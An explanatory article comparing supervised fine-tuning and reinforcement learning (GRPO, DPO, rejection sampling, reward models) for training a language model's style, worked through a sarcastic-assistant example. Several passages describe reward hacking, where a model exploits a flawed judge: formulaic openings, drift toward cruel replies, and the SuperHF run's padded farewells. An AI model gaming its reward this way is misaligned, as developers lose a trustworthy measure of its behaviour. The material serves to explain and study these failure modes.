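# Controlling a language model's style: supervised learning from examples versus reinforcement learning from judged responses

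## What are the two ways of training a style?

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its style is the tone, register, voice, length and format of its responses, as distinct from what they say. Developers can train a model to write in a particular style in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect example responses in that style and train the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own responses, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several common methods combine elements of both.

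### Style and content

A language model can state the same fact in different styles. If a user asks for the capital of Australia, a plain answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." A warm answer might be "It's Canberra! Lots of people guess Sydney, so it was well worth checking." A sarcastic answer might be "Canberra. Australia already had Sydney and Melbourne, so naturally it built a third city."

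Their content does not match exactly, though. The warm answer adds a claim about what other people guess, and the sarcastic one adds some history. This mixing of style and content is a known problem in text style transfer, the task of rewriting a text in another style while keeping its content. *What is wrong with style transfer for texts?* (2018) proposed counting an attribute as style only if any given information could appear in any style. Few attributes clearly pass this strict test. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) found no agreed definition of style in the field, and pointed to sentiment as a doubtful case, since turning a positive review into a negative one changes what the review says. According to *Text Style Transfer* (2020), researchers in practice mostly define style by the labels in their datasets, such as formal or informal. A later overview, also titled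 *Text Style Transfer* (2024), extends style beyond the sentence to how a writer organises paragraphs and moves between themes.

This test is harder to apply to sarcasm than to most styles, because sarcasm often states the opposite of what it means. If a user asked for the capital of Australia and missed the sarcasm in "Oh, Sydney, obviously", they would come away with the wrong answer. A workable rule is that two responses have the same content if a competent reader would take the same answer from both. In SFT, whoever writes or selects the examples applies this rule, while in RL the judge does.

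Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes further and calls style "intertwined with what the information is". One of the book's examples supports this. A user is panicking about a presentation the next day. The blunt reply and the warm reply both recommend practice and rest, but only the warm one suggests choosing one or two points for the audience to remember.

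### Why a pretrained model has no steady manner

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting pretrained or "base" model can write in many styles but doesn't keep to any one of them, because it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert shows a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two tidy sentences. Developers call this further training post-training, and it includes both SFT and RL.

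Instead of training a model, a developer can take the easier option of putting a style instruction in the system prompt, the background text that precedes a conversation. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the instruction is to talk like a pirate. But the instruction has to be included every time. Training aims to make the style the model's default by changing its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.

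Suppose a developer wants an assistant that is drily sarcastic but never cruel. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained eleven personas into small open models, including a sarcastic one close to what this developer wants. Training for each persona began with a "constitution", a hand-written list of about ten first-person statements. The sarcastic list includes dry humour, deadpan delivery and gentle mockery, which suit this developer, but also backhanded remarks and humour that stays "sharp, edgy", which don't.

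One example from Maiya and colleagues shows why the second half of the brief is harder. When asked where to buy steroids, the original model says it can't help. The sarcastic version also declines, but jokes that the user plans to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger. They describe this as a change of manner rather than content, since both replies are refusals. Whether the joke is dry or cruel depends on who is asking. A gym regular may laugh at it, but it could hurt a teenager who hates his body. So the brief has to specify that the model should mock the situation and not the person, and that it should use no sarcasm at all with, for example, a user whose grandfather is dying.

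### Imitating examples

To train the assistant by SFT, the developer first gathers prompts. These should resemble what users will send, so most will have no humor in them, such as a request for a spreadsheet formula or a recipe, or a complaint about traffic. Comedy writers could then write the replies, or a stronger language model could write them under instructions to be sarcastic. Maiya and colleagues used a larger model to write their in-character replies, with the constitution in its system prompt. They then deleted the system prompt from the data, leaving only the user's question and the in-character answer, so the model in training has to learn to reply in character by default.

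The developer reads through the replies, throws out the cruel ones and starts training. At each point in a reply, the model uses the prompt and the tokens so far to give a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights so that the token the writer used becomes more probable. Lambert explains in the lecture that developers usually leave the user's words out of this calculation so that the model learns to write replies rather than user messages.

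*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a system copies an expert's actions and receives no reward. Nothing in SFT measures sarcasm, so if half the example replies open with "Oh, good", the model is trained to copy that opening as much as the wit. Plain SFT also has no way to mark a response as one to avoid, so the model learns nothing from the cruel replies that the developer threw out.

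### Reinforcing judged responses

For RL the developer needs prompts but no replies, because the model in training writes them. Researchers call that model the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Given the question about Australia, the policy puts some probability on the plain answer, some on various sarcastic ones and a little on nonsense. Each response it writes during training is called a rollout. The developer samples several rollouts for each prompt and passes them to the judge for scoring. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), a study of instruction-following, sampled sixteen per prompt. The training algorithm then updates the weights to make the high scorers more probable and the low scorers less so, and the process repeats with new rollouts from the updated policy.

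Suppose the policy writes four answers. The first is plain, the second is the dry remark about building a third city, the third reads "Canberra, as any child with an atlas could have told you", and the fourth is sarcastic but seriously gives Sydney as the capital. A judge that scores only for sarcasm will reward the last three. The developer wants only the second, so the judge also has to penalize cruelty, as in the third, and error, as in the fourth.

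The judge can be a person, a classifier, or a language model with scoring instructions in its prompt. People are too slow to score every rollout in a long run, so developers often train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Reward models are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the better one. In an example from Lambert's lecture, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One response explains how air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, the other says "it's basically just physics", and the annotator picks the first. The sarcasm developer would need at least two kinds of pairs, some in which a dry reply is labeled better than a flat one and others in which a dry reply is labeled better than a sneering one. With only the first kind, the reward model could easily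 learn to always give the more biting reply a higher score.

Any such judge only approximates what the developer wants, and RL moves the policy towards whatever raises the score. If the reward model happens to favour replies that begin with "Oh, brilliant", most replies may soon begin that way. This is called reward hacking, where a flaw in the judge lets the score rise without an improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. The standard safeguard is a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, normally the model as it was before RL began. A coefficient, β, sets the size of the penalty. Lambert explains that the larger β is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it can change to raise its reward.

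The starting point also matters because RL works on responses that the policy already writes at least occasionally. If all sixteen rollouts for a prompt are earnest, the judge has no sarcasm to reward. When the model rarely writes in the target style, it makes sense to use SFT first and RL afterwards, which Jiang and colleagues describe as the usual sequence in any case. Much of the practical argument is therefore about what RL adds after SFT, and less about which to use alone.

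### Methods in between

The two pipelines differ in who writes the responses that the model trains on, and in whether training compares responses or has the model copy them. Changing only one of these produces the intermediate methods.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also learns from comparisons between responses, but it doesn't sample new ones during training. The developer assembles preference pairs in advance, and training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against a reference model. DPO doesn't need a separate reward model. A coefficient β again controls how far the model may move from the reference model. For the sarcastic assistant, the developer can now use a cruel reply as the worse response in a pair.

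A developer can also train a model to imitate its own best outputs. In this method, called rejection sampling, the model writes many responses to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer runs ordinary SFT on the winners. Lambert reports that successful versions have used ten to thirty or more responses per prompt. The developer can keep either the best response to every prompt or the best responses overall. In Lambert's example with five prompts, the second rule keeps two responses to one prompt and none to another. If the target style is sarcasm, that rule might leave out the prompts on which the assistant most needs practice, such as questions about spreadsheet formulas, because they invite fewer jokes than traffic jams or boastful users.

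| Method | Who writes the responses | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or another model | Every example, as a target to copy |
| Imitating own best outputs | The model itself, before each round of training | The top-scored responses, as targets to copy |
| DPO | Other models, the model itself or a mixture, usually before training | The contrast between a better and a worse response |
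| RL | The policy, afresh throughout training | A score for each rollout |

On-policy data consists of responses written by the current model. Lambert warns that people use the term loosely. In strict RL usage, the responses come from the exact current version of the policy, while in work on preference pairs they may come from a checkpoint saved before this stage of training began. Writers also differ in how they name the methods. Jiang and colleagues reserve "RL" for training with live rollouts, but many writers count DPO as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so a paper about RLHF may involve no rollouts.

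Real pipelines also mix the methods in ways the table does not show. Maiya and colleagues ran DPO first, with the larger model's in-character replies as the preferred responses and the small model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones. Then they had the newly trained model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and hold 2,000 conversations with itself. Finally, they used SFT to train the model to imitate this text, without a judge choosing the best of it.

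### Instructions about style

Users can also request a style. They may want a reply in under fifty words, in lower case, without commas or with a funny tone, and a model that ignores such requests has a style problem even if its default style is good. Instruction-following is broader than style because instructions can also concern content, but many of the instructions that researchers test are about form, and these are unusually easy to score.

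Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, listed 25 types of "verifiable instruction", which a simple program can check. The types include word counts, numbers of bullet points, all-lowercase text and a ban on commas. They contrast these with "write with a funny tone", for which they consider the standard unclear. A program can still wrongly fail a reply to a verifiable instruction. If a model is told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, a program that looks for an exact match will fail it because of the asterisks. Zhou and colleagues added a looser check that removes such marks and can ignore the first or last line, but it may pass a reply that breaks its word limit.

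Later work has kept the division. Peng and colleagues use code to check length, format and keyword requirements, which they call "hard" constraints, and a language model to check the remaining "soft" ones, including style. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) likewise classes "exactly 100 words" as a hard constraint and emotional tone as a soft one. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), the prompt for extracting checkable constraints explicitly excludes tone, style, mood and humour. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes the same division among benchmarks, some of which rely on programs and others on language-model judges.

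These papers tend to use "style" only for the qualities that a program cannot check. The broader definition also includes length and format, which a program can check. The sarcasm developer has requirements of both kinds. A few lines of code can enforce "at most three sentences, no emoji", but no comparable program exists for "dry" or "never cruel". A list of forbidden insults would not help much, because the remark about the child with an atlas contains no rude word. A flat, earnest reply of two sentences would pass every check that the developer could write in code.

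## What does each method teach the model?

SFT and RL both change a model's style by changing the probabilities it gives to tokens, and their formulas for doing so share the main term. They differ in who writes the responses used for training and in how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability, which is enough to make the sarcastic assistant turn out very differently under each method.

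### The two objectives

Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives to a response y after a prompt x. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y. SFT minimizes this loss, averaged over the examples in the dataset:

SFT loss = −log π(y | x)

The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum, so each token adds its own amount to the loss. A token that the model gave a 90% chance adds about 0.1, and one that it gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6.

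Training reduces the loss by moving the weights along a gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the log-probability of the response fastest. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models for mathematics, compares training methods by the coefficient each one puts on this gradient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1. Suppose a comedy writer answers a complaint about traffic with "Oh, good, the ring road again. At least the view never changes." SFT makes the deadpan second sentence more likely, but it applies the same coefficient to the "Oh", the length and the guess that the user was on a ring road. Over a large dataset, such accidental features mostly average out unless many examples share them.

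Jiang and colleagues point out another weakness, which SFT shares with behaviour cloning. During training, the model predicts the next token after text that the writer wrote, but in use it has to continue its own text. If it opens with a joke that no writer would have made, its training included no example of how to continue, and one error can lead to the next.

The RL objective is:

RL objective = average reward − β × KL(π ‖ ref)

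Here the average is over responses generated by the policy, and "ref" is the reference model. KL(π ‖ ref) is the average of log π(y | x) − log ref(y | x) over those responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the reference model gives low probability.

It may seem odd that training can follow the gradient of a score when the judge might be a person. Lambert derives the answer from a standard identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the gradient of the average reward is therefore the average, over the policy's own responses, of

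reward × gradient of log π(y | x)

The second factor is the one SFT uses. The judge's score only multiplies this factor, so the training algorithm doesn't need information about how the judge arrived at the score.

The raw reward is a poor multiplier, though. If the judge scores from 0 to 1, no response gets a negative reward, so training makes even bad responses more likely whenever it samples them. Developers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. Lambert shows that subtracting a baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

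In reinforcement learning, the judge usually gives one score to the whole response, so training raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together, including incidental phrases. If "Oh, good" opens as many poor responses as good ones, the increases and decreases roughly cancel. The phrase becomes more common only if the judge happens to favour it.

### The group-average method, step by step

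An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the baseline with an additional model, often as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs less compute because it calculates the baseline from the rollouts instead.

Suppose that the assistant has only three possible replies to the traffic complaint. Before training it gives the plain one a probability of 0.70, the mildly sarcastic one 0.25 and the cruel one 0.05. The developer's judge looks for sarcasm and little else, so it scores them 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0. One round of GRPO then goes like this:

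1. The policy writes a group of responses to the prompt, say sixteen. A typical group has eleven plain replies, four mild ones and one cruel one.
2. The judge scores each response.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward (about 0.31) from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (also about 0.31). A plain reply gets an advantage of −0.66, a mild one +1.26 and the cruel one +2.22.
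4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage, and the weights move accordingly. A limit called clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability too far from what it was when the policy wrote the rollouts.
5. The KL penalty, which GRPO adds to the loss separately, pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Then the updated policy writes new responses.

The cruel reply is reinforced more strongly than any other single response, but the four mild ones together are reinforced more. Mild sarcasm therefore grows fastest early in training, and a developer who reads some samples at this point will probably be pleased. As mild replies come to dominate, the average reward rises towards 0.7 and their advantage shrinks to zero, leaving the cruel reply as the only one with an above-average reward.

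Dividing by the standard deviation can turn small, random differences in the judge's scores into large updates, which matters for style because it is hard to score. If a judge gives fifteen replies 0.70 and the sixteenth 0.71, the sixteenth gets an advantage of about +3.9, more than the cruel reply got for a real difference. The simplest form of the method, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains it, only subtracts the average. In either form, if all sixteen replies get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the judge's scores.

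### Where RL ends up

The penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive it in a few lines. For one prompt, and leaving x out of the notation, the policy should maximize the average over its own responses of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / ref(y))

Dividing by β and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimize, log(π(y) / ref(y)) − r(y)/β. This equals the logarithm of π(y) divided by ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Those products don't add up to 1 over all responses, so the next step is to divide each by their sum, Z, which turns them into a probability distribution:

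q(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimize is now KL(π ‖ q) − log Z. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is q itself. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that any other policy falls short of the objective's best value by exactly β × KL(π ‖ q).

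For the traffic complaint at β = 0.2, the plain reply has a weight of 0.70 × exp(0.5) = 1.15, the mild one 0.25 × exp(3.5) = 8.28 and the cruel one 0.05 × exp(5) = 7.42. Dividing each weight by their sum, 16.85, gives the third row of this table (figures are rounded).

| Policy | Plain | Mild | Cruel | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| RL optimum, β = 1 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
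| RL optimum, β = 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| RL optimum, β = 0.05 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | nearly 1.00 |

Before RL, the cruel reply is a fifth as probable as the mild one. RL multiplies that ratio by exp(0.3/β), where 0.3 is how much higher the cruel reply's reward is. At β = 1 the factor is 1.35. At β = 0.05 it is about 400, so the judge's small preference makes the cruel reply about 80 times as probable as the mild one.

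The coefficient β sets how far the model moves toward replies the judge scores highly, but changing it can't correct the judge's scores. No value of β gives the mild reply more than about 52%. The mild reply reaches that peak near β = 0.27, where the cruel reply already has 32%. If the judge instead gave cruelty a score of 0, the optimum at β = 0.2 would be 12% plain, 87% mild and under 1% cruel.

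Several recent papers study this concentration on the top-scoring option. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same formula for a model choosing between problem-solving strategies, along with a lower bound on the probability of the best one. In the traffic example, the bound gives the cruel reply a probability of at least 95% at β = 0.05. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the concentration to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that with any penalty above zero, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every option the reference model could produce. In the table, the plain reply's probability at β = 0.05 is about two in ten million, so users would almost never see it.

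SFT's target is the dataset itself, so it has no such formula. Suppose the developer collects example replies to complaints like this one, of which 10% are plain, 85% mildly sarcastic and 5% cruel. The loss is lowest when the policy's probabilities match those shares, so training moves the policy towards them. The cruel replies that the developer missed therefore stay at about 5%, whereas their share grew under RL. The comparison favours SFT because it assumes that someone has already produced a dataset that is 85% right, while the RL judge is wrong about what the developer cares about most.

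### Forward and reverse KL

Both methods can be written as minimizing a KL divergence between the model's distribution π and a target distribution, but in opposite directions. Up to a constant, SFT minimizes the forward divergence KL(data ‖ π), which averages over the examples in the dataset. RL minimizes the reverse divergence KL(π ‖ q), where q is its target, and this averages over the model's own responses.

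Both divergences are zero when the policy matches its target exactly, so the direction matters only when the policy can't match it. For example, suppose the target is the dataset's mix of 10% plain, 85% mild and 5% cruel replies, and two policies miss it. The narrow policy writes the mild reply 99.8% of the time and each of the others 0.1% of the time. The broad policy writes 30% plain, 55% mild and 15% cruel replies.

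| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (0.1%, 99.8%, 0.1%) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Broad (30%, 55%, 15%) | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The broad policy scores better on the forward measure. One example in ten is plain, and the forward measure heavily penalizes the narrow policy for giving plain replies a hundredth of the probability they should have. The narrow policy scores better on the reverse measure, because it writes plain replies so rarely that getting their frequency wrong adds little to its penalty. The reverse measure penalizes the broad policy for writing plain and cruel replies three times as often as it should.

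*Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) reports that forward KL tends to cover everything in the target, including its rare parts, while reverse KL tends to settle on the most probable part. The paper adds that models flexible enough to match the target closely may show less of either tendency. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that a model will collapse onto a few responses when β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal distribution.

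*ARMOR* (2026) measured both the forward and reverse divergence from the reference model while training language models by RL. Raising β sharply reduced the reverse divergence, which the penalty targets, but the forward divergence fell much more slowly. So a model can be close to its starting point by the penalty's measure and still have lost some of its original behavior. The experiments covered lines of reasoning and did not test whether tones of voice disappear in the same way.

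### How DPO follows from the same optimum

DPO comes from reading the formula for q backwards. If a reward determines the best policy, then the best policy also reveals the reward:

r(y) = β log(q(y) / ref(y)) + β log Z

The sum Z runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a real model. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it with the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the probability that a judge picks one response over another depends only on the difference between their rewards. That probability is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). For the traffic complaint, a judge with the rewards above would pick the cruel reply over the mild one σ(0.3), or 57%, of the time. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z, and it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the policy in place of q gives a loss that needs only preference pairs:

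DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(better) / ref(better)) − β log(π(worse) / ref(worse)))

Direct preference optimization updates the model more strongly on a pair of responses when the model's current probabilities imply the wrong ranking. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

If annotators choose the mild reply over the cruel one nine times out of ten, the implied reward gap is log 9, about 2.2. With β = 1, a gap of that size takes the mild reply from 5 times as probable as the cruel one to 45 times. If the annotators choose the mild reply every time, no finite gap minimizes the loss, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops it. The loss also depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both replies become less probable and the probability they lose goes to a third kind of reply that nobody labeled.

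In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2-large, to continue film reviews with positive sentiment. A sentiment classifier labeled the preference pairs and scored the results. Across 22 training runs with different settings, DPO earned the highest reward at every distance from the reference model, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. Since DPO and PPO have the same optimum, the result reflects how efficiently each method approaches it. It doesn't show that people would have found the reviews more positive, because the study's human raters compared summaries of forum posts, not film reviews.

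### Imitating filtered responses

SFT can come close to RL if the developer changes which replies the model imitates, as rejection sampling does by keeping only the best of N replies. With the same flawed judge and N = 4, the winners for the traffic complaint would be 24% plain, 57% mild and 19% cruel. The cruel share rises to 56% with N = 16 and 96% with N = 64. Raising N has much the same effect as lowering β, except that picking a winner uses only the ranking, so a cruel reply that beats a mild one by 0.003 is treated the same as one that beats it by 0.3.

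In *SuperHF*, a student project, Chatain, Mukobi and Fulford had a one-billion-parameter model write many answers to a prompt, fine-tuned it on the answer that a reward model scored highest, and repeated this with 2,000 prompts. The reward rose steadily, but the model's scores on separate tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all fell. By the end, it was closing an answer about foreign currency with "Have a great day too :) bye for now!" and several more lines of good wishes. Their PPO runs for comparison never learned much, so the project doesn't show which method is better, but it does show that imitating examples doesn't prevent reward hacking when the judge selects the examples.

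If the developer instead keeps every response that the reference model wrote and weights each one's SFT loss by exp(r/β), the policy that minimizes the weighted loss is exactly q, the RL optimum. At β = 0.2, a cruel reply would count 90 times as much as a plain one. Filtering is a cruder form of this weighting that gives the winners a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 0.

*DeepSeekMath* compared filtering with GRPO on mathematics, using a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on correct solutions worked clearly better when they were sampled from the current model than when they were sampled once at the start. The difference appeared late in training, when the model had moved away from its starting point. GRPO did better still. It can make responses less likely as well as more likely, and by different amounts, whereas filtering treats every accepted response alike. The judge in those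 experiments learned from solutions that were either right or wrong, so the gap between methods could be smaller or larger when the judge is estimating dryness.

Conversely, ordinary SFT can be described as an unusual kind of RL. Jiang and colleagues imagine a policy that samples responses and gets a reward only when it reproduces the example word for word. If that reward is 1 divided by the probability of reproducing the example, the average gradient is exactly that of SFT. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, add that SFT maximizes a lower bound on such a word-for-word reward, and that the bound becomes looser as the policy moves away from where it started. They regard the 1/probability factor as a fault because it grows without limit as the example's probability under the model approaches zero.

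One remedy is to multiply the loss by the model's own probability for the example, which cancels the factor. Zhu and colleagues add a KL penalty to keep this stable. With 10,000 medical training examples, their version raised average accuracy on medical questions from 31% to 42%, while plain SFT reached 33%. A similar correction seems unlikely to help with style. The tokens that carry an unfamiliar style are often ones to which the model assigns low probability, so a method that gives those tokens less weight might teach the model the grammar of a sarcastic reply but not the sarcasm.

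The same tension appears in Zhang, Dai and Peng's *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025). For each prompt, they collected answers from several models and ran SFT on the answer to which the model being trained already assigned the highest probability. On coding and mathematics, this scored up to 13.8 percentage points higher than training on the strongest available model's answers. Applied directly to the traffic complaint, the rule would select the plain reply. A developer could still use it by first collecting several drily sarcastic replies and then picking the most probable one.

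### What RL cannot find

In the formula for q, a response with a reference probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever its reward. Language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how rarely some responses are sampled. Suppose the perfect dry remark has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward of 1.0, while the plain reply's reward is 0.1. At β = 0.05, the formula would make the remark far more probable than the plain reply. But the model can't learn from the remark's reward until the remark is sampled, which at sixteen rollouts per visit would take about 62,500 visits to the prompt on average.

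This limit is less strict when the wanted style is less rare. If each rollout has a 5% chance of showing the style, a group of sixteen will contain it at least once 56% of the time, compared with under 2% of the time if the chance is 0.1%. The probability also differs between prompts, and sarcasm learned on one kind could spread to others, so a developer would benefit from sampling rollouts on many kinds of prompts before concluding that the style is too rare for RL to reinforce.

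*DeepSeekMath* similarly found that after RL, the model's most common answer to a problem was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right did not improve. The paper concludes that RL had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not added new ability. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025), a guide for developers, likewise lists tasks where the model has no initial skill as a poor fit for RL. SFT does not have this restriction, because the loss on an example is largest when the model is least likely to have written it. In RL, the developer can also make a rare style more common without needing examples, by putting a style instruction in the system prompt while the model writes its rollouts.

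### Examples, judgements and computing cost

SFT needs someone who can write in the style, while RL needs someone or something that can recognize it, which is often easier to find. Rafailov and colleagues note that people's comparisons of two responses are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Picking the driest of sixteen remarks about a spreadsheet formula, for example, takes less work than writing a dry one. But an SFT developer can read the dataset before training and know roughly what the model will be like, whereas an RL developer has to trust the judge to assess responses the model hasn't generated yet.

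Published recipes give only a rough guide to how much data is needed, since they were meant for general assistants. Lambert describes the early recipe, from around the release of ChatGPT, as about 10,000 written examples, 100,000 prompts with comparisons to train the reward model, and another 100,000 prompts for RL. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs and 10,000 prompts for its final RL stage, which concentrated on skills such as mathematics. A single style should need far less data. For DPO, OpenAI suggests thousands to tens of thousands of pairs.

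Pairs can also be easy to produce. OpenAI's guide demonstrates DPO with a made-up company that wants a cheerful support agent. The 500 pairs come from giving one small model two different system prompts. The preferred replies are "outrageously friendly", and the rejected ones are terse and lack empathy. These pairs clearly show that friendlier replies are better, but they include no reply that is too cheerful, so they don't show how much cheerfulness is too much.

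RL takes more compute than SFT because the model has to generate the responses it learns from. In SFT the response already exists, so the model can process all its tokens in parallel and update once. In RL the policy first writes each rollout one token at a time, then the judge scores it, and the reference model also processes it if there is a KL penalty. *DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty with a weight (β) of 0.04 and sampled 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions. A single pass through that pool would produce about nine million responses of up to 1,024 tokens each. Zhu and colleagues report that their modified SFT used 3% as much training compute as full RL.

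The methods also need different amounts of memory. SFT needs only the model being trained, and DPO adds the reference model. GRPO with a reward model needs three models, and PPO needs a fourth to estimate the baseline. Lambert notes that many developers who train models for reasoning now drop the KL penalty, which removes the reference model and the memory it uses. Their judges can check whether an answer is correct, while a judge of sarcasm only estimates how sarcastic a reply is. With that kind of judge, dropping the penalty is the same as setting β to zero, which makes every reply cruel in the traffic example.

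## How is a reward for style built?

In RL, the judge has to give each response a numerical score. Developers build judges of style in four main ways: they fit a reward model to preference pairs, train a classifier to detect the style, measure how closely a response resembles texts in that style, or ask a language model to score the response against a rubric.

| Judge | What it reads | What it learns from | Training loss | Output |
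|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A prompt and a response | Pairs of responses with the better one marked | −log of the probability it gives to the marked choice | A score with no fixed range |
| Style classifier | Usually the response alone | Texts labeled with a style | −log of the probability it gives to the correct label | A probability from 0 to 1 |
| Similarity model | The response and a reference text | Pairs of texts labeled with how alike they are | A penalty for missing the labeled similarity | A similarity, usually from 0 to 1 |
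| Language model with a rubric | The prompt, the response and the rubric | Nothing new, or example judgements | None, or the SFT and RL objectives | A rating, or a choice between two responses |

### Reward models fitted to preference pairs

A reward model usually begins as a copy of a language model. In the most common design, which Lambert lays out in the online RLHF Book, the developer adds one small layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of a response into a single score, r. During training the model scores both responses in a preference pair. The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, converts the two scores into the probability that the annotator would pick the better response:

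P(better) = exp(r(better)) / (exp(r(better)) + exp(r(worse))) = σ(r(better) − r(worse))

The loss is −log P(better), as in DPO, but the scores come from a separate model, which can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

Suppose an annotator prefers a dry reply to the traffic complaint over a sneering one, and the untrained reward model scores them 0.4 and 1.2. The model gives the annotator's choice a probability of σ(−0.8), or 31%, and the loss is 1.17. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. Once they reach 1.5 and −0.5, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The pair then has less influence on training, because the strength of its effect on the scores is 1 minus the probability, and this difference has fallen from 0.69 to 0.12.

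The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both would not change it. A score of 1.5 therefore means little by itself, and scores for different prompts may not be comparable. GRPO can still use such scores because it compares each response only with others to the same prompt. The size of the gaps between scores does matter. In the formula for the RL optimum, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

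A plain preference label doesn't record how much better one response is. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses, which trained it to score a pair rated 5 and 2 further apart than a pair rated 5 and 4. A developer training a model's style could use a margin to penalize cruelty more than flatness. But Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its gains shrank as training scaled up.

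Developers can generate the pairs without annotators, as with OpenAI's cheerful support agent. In *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025), a teacher model writes a fragmented, absurd film review and a conventional one. Both reviews enter the dataset twice. The absurd review counts as better under a system prompt that asks for absurdity, and the conventional review counts as better under one that asks for convention. The paper uses its pairs for DPO, but they could also train a reward model that reads the system prompt. The sarcasm developer could get dry, flat and sneering replies in the same way. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues used a group of language-model agents to curate the pairs for a reward model that scored Chinese greetings.

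The pairs show the reward model which reply was chosen but not why, however the developer gets them. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as multidimensional but "squashed into one number". If the preferred dry replies also tend to be shorter than the rejected sneering ones, the reward model can lower its loss by giving shorter replies higher scores.

### Biases from the base model

A reward model's scores depend on the language model it was built on as well as on the preference pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, had each of ten leading open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Google's Gemma tended to give higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built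 on Meta's Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills". The ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma group included, on average, five relationship words and no achievement words. The Llama group's top ten averaged 3.7 relationship words and 2.3 achievement words.

These ten models differed in their training data too, so Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the same pairs with the same settings, starting from a small Llama or a small Gemma. The gap was widest at the start, but in a run on about 77,000 pairs it stopped narrowing a third of the way through. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. The original language models already showed the same leanings in the probabilities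 they gave to these words.

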